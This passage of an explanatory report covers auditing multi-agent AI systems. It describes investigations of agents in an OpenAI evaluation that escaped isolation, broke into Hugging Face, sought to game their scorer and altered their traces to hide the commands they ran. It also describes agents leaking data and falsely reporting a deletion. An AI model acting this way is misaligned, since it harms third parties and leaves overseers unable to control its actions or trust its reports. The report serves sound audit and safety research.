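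But suppose that four of the five percentage points come from policy summaries that omit the exception for replacements. The checking agent reads the same summaries, so it misses all of these errors, and the rate is 4.1% (4% + 1% × 10%). A correct fault tree shows the missing exception as a cause of both agents' mistakes. Davis and colleagues cite an auditing proposal that uses component fault trees, a related technique, to model how errors pass between components.

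System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of failure. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that it treats accidents as the result of inadequate control within a system, not as chains of component failures. Analysts model the system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently started applying the method to frontier AI. For the refund system, its five steps could look like this:

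1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The shop could lose money, or a customer could lose a refund they are owed. One hazard is a payment that the refund rules don't allow.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Staff set the rules and approve large refunds. The checking agent controls the payments tool, and its feedback consists of the order record and the tool's confirmations.
3. **List the unsafe commands.** The table below does this for the checking agent's command to pay.
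4. **Work out how each could happen.** Suppose the warehouse approves a replacement at 10 a.m., but the order record doesn't show it until midnight. If the customer asks for a refund at 3 p.m., the checking agent finds no replacement and pays.
5. **Write a requirement that prevents it.** For example, the warehouse's approval must immediately block refunds on that order.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
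|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The checking agent never pays a valid claim |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The agent pays for an order that has already had a replacement |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent pays before the order record shows the replacement |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | This doesn't apply to a single payment, but a hold on a suspicious account could end before staff finish their review |

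In the example of the delayed record, the warehouse, the database and the agent all work as their makers intended. An analyst could add the delay to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, whereas an analyst using STPA asks about timing and feedback for every command. But STPA covers worst cases without estimating how likely they are. An auditor could use it to find hazards, then draw fault trees for the most serious ones where the failure rates are known.

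The audit's own tools can also create hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model for safety analysis. It identifies hazards such as a model call that the software never logs, two documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report released with unresolved validation errors. An auditor who uses a model to read traces needs to guard against the same problems. The paper also identifies cost as the main limit on STPA's use, which matters to a small organization.

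### An audit of the refund system

The table sets out nine steps for auditing the refund system, with the evidence each one needs and who has to provide access.

| Step | Evidence | Access needed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundary and requirements | Refund rules, contracts, written pass marks | The shop |
| 2. Inventory | Every component and interface, with its owner and version | The shop, and suppliers for parts inside their services |
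| 3. Hazards | Control structure, past complaints, interviews | Staff and, if possible, the suppliers' engineers |
| 4. Component tests | Results for each agent and tool on known cases | The shop, and test accounts from the suppliers |
| 5. Interface tests | Specifications and the exact messages exchanged | The companies on both sides |
| 6. Whole-system runs | Results from a copy that moves no real money | The shop and the payments company |
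| 7. Trace review | Full traces, order records and bank records | The shop and its bank |
| 8. Monitoring | Daily test results, complaints, notices of changes | The shop and every supplier |
| 9. Triggers for a new audit | A written list of changes and events | The shop and every supplier |

The audit of the refund system should cover everything from the customer's message to the arrival of the money, including the staff who approve large refunds. The auditor should also state what the audit leaves out. The requirements need to be precise before anyone looks at the results. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows why. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that the news organisation ProPublica found racial differences in how often the tool wrongly predicted that people would reoffend. The developer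 replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. Similarly, "95% accurate" could mean that the refund system handles 95% of requests correctly, or 95% of the money.

For the inventory, the auditor can compare the shop's diagram with a week of network records. This might reveal a component that nobody listed, such as a service that translates messages. Besides the five components described so far, the inventory must include the search tool, the order database and the model service that all four agents call.

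Each hazard on the list then needs at least one test. The auditor can test the search tool with questions whose answers are known, and send the payments tool two simultaneous refund requests for the same order. The auditor can also test how the model handles refund cases through the supplier's ordinary paid service, but cannot use that service to find out how the supplier built or trained the model.

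An auditor can start testing an interface by asking both companies what its messages mean. Suppose the shop says that "success" from the payments tool means the customer has the money, while the payments company says it means the payment has been placed in a queue. The auditor has then found a fault in the interface before anyone runs the system. To see the fault's effect, the auditor can simulate a bank that rejects the payment after the tool has reported success, then check whether anyone at the shop finds out.

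For the whole-system runs, the auditor should choose the requests, keep them secret and send them by the same route as customers' messages. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about tests that companies can manipulate. Some runs should also simulate losing a supplier. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial startup, unexpectedly lost access to Anthropic's Claude and could appeal only through an online form. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The auditor could switch off the model partway through a run and check that unfinished cases go to staff and that no customer is paid twice.

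During the trace review, software can compare every trace with the bank's records. Suppose a month's traces show 24,000 payments and the bank shows 24,012. There could be 20 payments with no trace and 8 traced payments that never reached a customer, so the auditor has to match the payments one by one. The auditor should then read the traces of every mismatch and every large refund, along with a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can show how often mistakes occur in ordinary cases, because mismatches and large refunds are more likely to contain mistakes.

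Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how long a person takes to trace a failure to its source. The auditor could plant a wrong price in a test case, show staff the resulting refund and time their search. If the search takes two days, the shop may issue many more wrong refunds before it finds a real fault.

Monitoring continues after the audit, since any of the suppliers may change its product. The shop's contracts could require two weeks' notice of such changes. The list of triggers should also specify which steps to repeat:

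- A new model version requires new tests of all four agents and new whole-system runs.
- A new field in the intake form requires tests of every interface that the form crosses.
- A new payments company requires the auditor to start again from the inventory.
- A serious wrong payment that no test anticipated requires a new hazard analysis.

### When the model supplier withholds access

Auditors have different levels of access to a system. Vadlamani and colleagues write that internal teams usually have "white-box" access to the model's internals and training process. Trusted outside auditors often have "grey-box" access, such as documentation and controlled tests. Independent researchers and users usually have "black-box" access, which means they can only send inputs and observe outputs. In the refund example, the auditor has good access to the shop's records but only black-box access to the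 model.

| Claim | Can the auditor support it without the supplier's records? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system decided 344 of 400 test requests correctly last week | Yes | Nothing more |
| The payments tool rejects a second full refund on an order | Yes, because the test doesn't depend on the model | Nothing more |
| The system will do as well next month | No, because the supplier may change the model | A fixed version, or notice of changes followed by new tests |
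| The model itself produced a wrong refusal | Not always, because a filter on the supplier's servers might have produced it | The supplier's log of that call |
| The model never saw the test requests in training | Not for old requests, although the auditor can write new ones | Records of the training data |
| No message can make the model break the refund rules | No, because the auditor can try only some messages | A limit outside the model, such as a cap in the payments tool |

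Withheld access therefore limits what an audit can conclude, but the audit can still be useful. The auditor should state in the report which claims the evidence supports, for which version and dates, and which claims it can't settle. If the main requirement depends on the missing evidence, the auditor shouldn't give an overall pass. For example, suppose the shop has promised to explain every refusal, but some refusals may come from a filter that only the supplier can examine. The auditor then can't confirm that the shop keeps its promise.

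The same problem has affected large companies. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine. They argue that trade secrets don't justify withholding access, since other industries also have them. For example, regulators in an international audit programme for medical devices have full access to the systems they audit. But a small shop may have little power to demand such access in a contract, so it may have to rely on the law.

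### What the law requires of whole systems

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from general-purpose systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Davis and colleagues explain that doing so creates a general-purpose system. The Act's definition also requires that the system can serve a variety of purposes, so one that only handles refunds may not qualify.

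Davis and colleagues cite legal research that finds only two obligations aimed directly at general-purpose systems: providers must mark outputs as artificially generated, in a form software can read, and must cooperate with the authorities. The Act also regulates AI systems according to their use, with the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Davis and colleagues find that the Act expects audits but gives little guidance on where in a system they should take place, who should take part or what they should assess. It is also unclear how much a company must modify someone else's model before it takes on legal obligations of its own.

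Illinois has gone further on audits, but its law, SB 315, applies to model developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls. California's and New York's laws on frontier models don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

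The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, applies its audit requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. A supplier could use similar terms to grant access while protecting its secrets.

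This law would not require the refund shop to commission an audit. If the shop's model supplier had to commission one, it would cover how the supplier manages catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Senate's text also excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The shop would therefore learn almost nothing about its refunds from a clean audit report on its supplier.

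California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 before they sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI model or system needs to comply with state law. It can cover a whole system, but the law doesn't require anyone to commission an audit, and it doesn't specify tests of interfaces. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

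The law does address independence and missing evidence. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and an audit firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Each report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. If the refund audit fell under this law, the report would have to disclose a material gap left by the model supplier's refusal. A related bill, SB 813, directs the same state agency to regulate organisations that independently assess the risks of AI systems and models, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

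Official US guidance on monitoring covers more of a system than these laws do. Vadlamani and colleagues report that NIST divides monitoring after deployment into six categories: how well the system functions, how its infrastructure operates, how people interact with it, its safety and security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. They say the operational category includes logging, data pipelines and failures that arise when subsystems connect. For the shop, this would cover the delay between when the warehouse approves a replacement and when it appears in the order record, which an audit of the model alone would miss.

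## What have investigations of real incidents found about causes and responsibility?

One of the best-documented failures of interacting agents had no single cause. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August 2026, reconstruct the events. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the independent investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

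### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can attack a program through a given security flaw. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to find out what the models could do. Each agent worked in its own environment and was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet. But the agents could all fetch software from the same package store, and on 8 July some of them began leaving messages there.

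By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online, and the next day others used flaws in the company's systems to reach private data. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July many stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

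About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares alone don't show that agents on the internal model were more likely to attack, because the shares also depend on how many agents ran on each model in total.

### The investigators' records

The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 traces. The traces included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI first supplied about 285 traces found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they overrepresented agents that attacked. It later added a set of 1,196, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board.

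The investigators corrected some mistakes during the later visits. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that assigned work to many others.

The investigators checked how complete the traces were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but many traces had gaps, so the recorded actions covered only a little over 90%. The traces also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time.

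Some of the records were false. The agents expected a grader to read their traces, so they developed ways to make a trace show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. All were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out tampering that was harder to detect. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means different logs. An investigator should compare traces with a record the agents can't change, as the auditor of the refund system does with the bank's records.

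Many traces were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. This cost about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per trace. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent in the incident had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it may have shared the weaknesses it was supposed to find. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected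 them.

### Motives and coordination

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that its attack had succeeded. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce flags without carrying out the intended attacks. But they had been told in their instructions that other approaches would fail, and they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that a grader would check their traces. OpenAI ran no such check, so according to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The attack therefore resulted partly from the agents' false assumption about how their submissions would be checked.

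OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's data contain evidence for both motives. An analysis agent labelled why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, often giving one agent several labels.

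| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or traces of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in about 60% of cases, and solutions or traces in about 30%. However, METR didn't check the labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. The distinction affects what OpenAI should fix, since hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent from trying to find out how it will be graded.

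In a sample of 10 to 30 traces, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or other agents' actions as outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the traces found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

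The agents coordinated their work without a designated orchestrator. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents also developed rules for vetoing risky actions, but these rules didn't always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. METR concludes that the group achieved some things a single agent probably couldn't have, although METR never saw the group find a general way to fool the scorer.

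The idea of a decisive error is hard to apply to such a group. Even stopping the agent that started the main message board would probably not have kept the agents apart, because others had begun using a different board about five hours earlier.

### Models, isolation, test design and monitoring

OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company reviewed one of the runs used to train the model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. This makes training a plausible cause, but measuring its contribution would require a comparable training run without such rewards.

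Isolation between the agents failed because they shared the package store. In May, agents were already leaving notes there using a login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents took administrator control of the store. OpenAI then replaced the store, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents, which still shared storage, had found another way to leave messages.

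The test included tasks that agents probably couldn't complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board if they could reason for longer. These two effects may overlap, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working.

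Monitoring produced several warnings before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A tool detected unusual scanning of the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the store offline and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
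| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that a review system from its products, which uses a second model to check risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Such flags help only if staff act on them, and in June staff received a warning but let the run continue.

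Measuring how much each condition contributed would require replaying the incident with one condition changed at a time. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and locked it away. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The closest available evidence comes from an evaluation that OpenAI created afterwards. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the harness and prompt together matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Even a low rate can be dangerous when agents share their discoveries. If 700 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and any of them could post a working method for the rest.

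### What a misconfigured test explains

A faulty test environment can explain why an agent couldn't complete its task and how it could reach other systems, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent tried to reach them. In one training run in May, an agent needed a file it couldn't access. It could have reported the problem, but instead it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file.

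In July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were probably no more than 6% of them. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of those joined the attack. The environment made it possible for agents to find the board, but the high rate of joining depended on how the models behaved once they were there. The 90% figure can't be applied to all the agents, because those on the board had often found it while looking for ways to cheat.

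OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI's own chronology makes this combination look less rare, since it shows that agents had also built message boards in May and June. METR says similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

Investigators also have to decide which incidents belong together. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security-testing company, as separate from the Hugging Face incident. Separate incidents could still have a common cause, such as training that rewards agents for getting around obstacles. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

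### Independence and responsibility

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would be effective. Most of the evidence on these matters therefore comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question. OpenAI did hire outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

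OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from METR's report. METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep sharing information influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

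METR has also proposed broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address its causes. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

A better explanation of the causes still wouldn't settle who was at fault. The exposed credentials belonged to Hugging Face users, and both Hugging Face's systems and the package store had security flaws. But OpenAI launched the agents, and before the attack only OpenAI had both the warnings from June and early July and the power to stop the tests.

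### Agents with several users

Failures between agents and people also occur on a much smaller scale. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, long-term memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper describes eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted.

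Several failures depended on an agent acting on requests from someone other than its owner. One agent gave such a requester a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A third was asked to delete an email containing a secret. It reset its own email program, which cut off its access to the account, and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

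An agent could also respond to one person in a way that harmed others. In one case, an agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used this mistake to demand larger and larger concessions. The agent agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. It changed its behavior as soon as its owner intervened.

Other failures required at least two agents. When a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, they did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The paper also describes agents passing on unsafe practices and libellous claims. But another failure required only one user and one agent. The agent's replies on politically sensitive topics broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the model's supplier.

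The researchers also describe a case in which an owner misjudged the cause. The owner shut down one of two agents that seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. A record of who sent each message would have shown this.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. The shop could use their cases to design tests for the refund system. If the shop tests only with customers who ask about their own orders, it won't learn whether the intake agent would reveal one customer's address to another.
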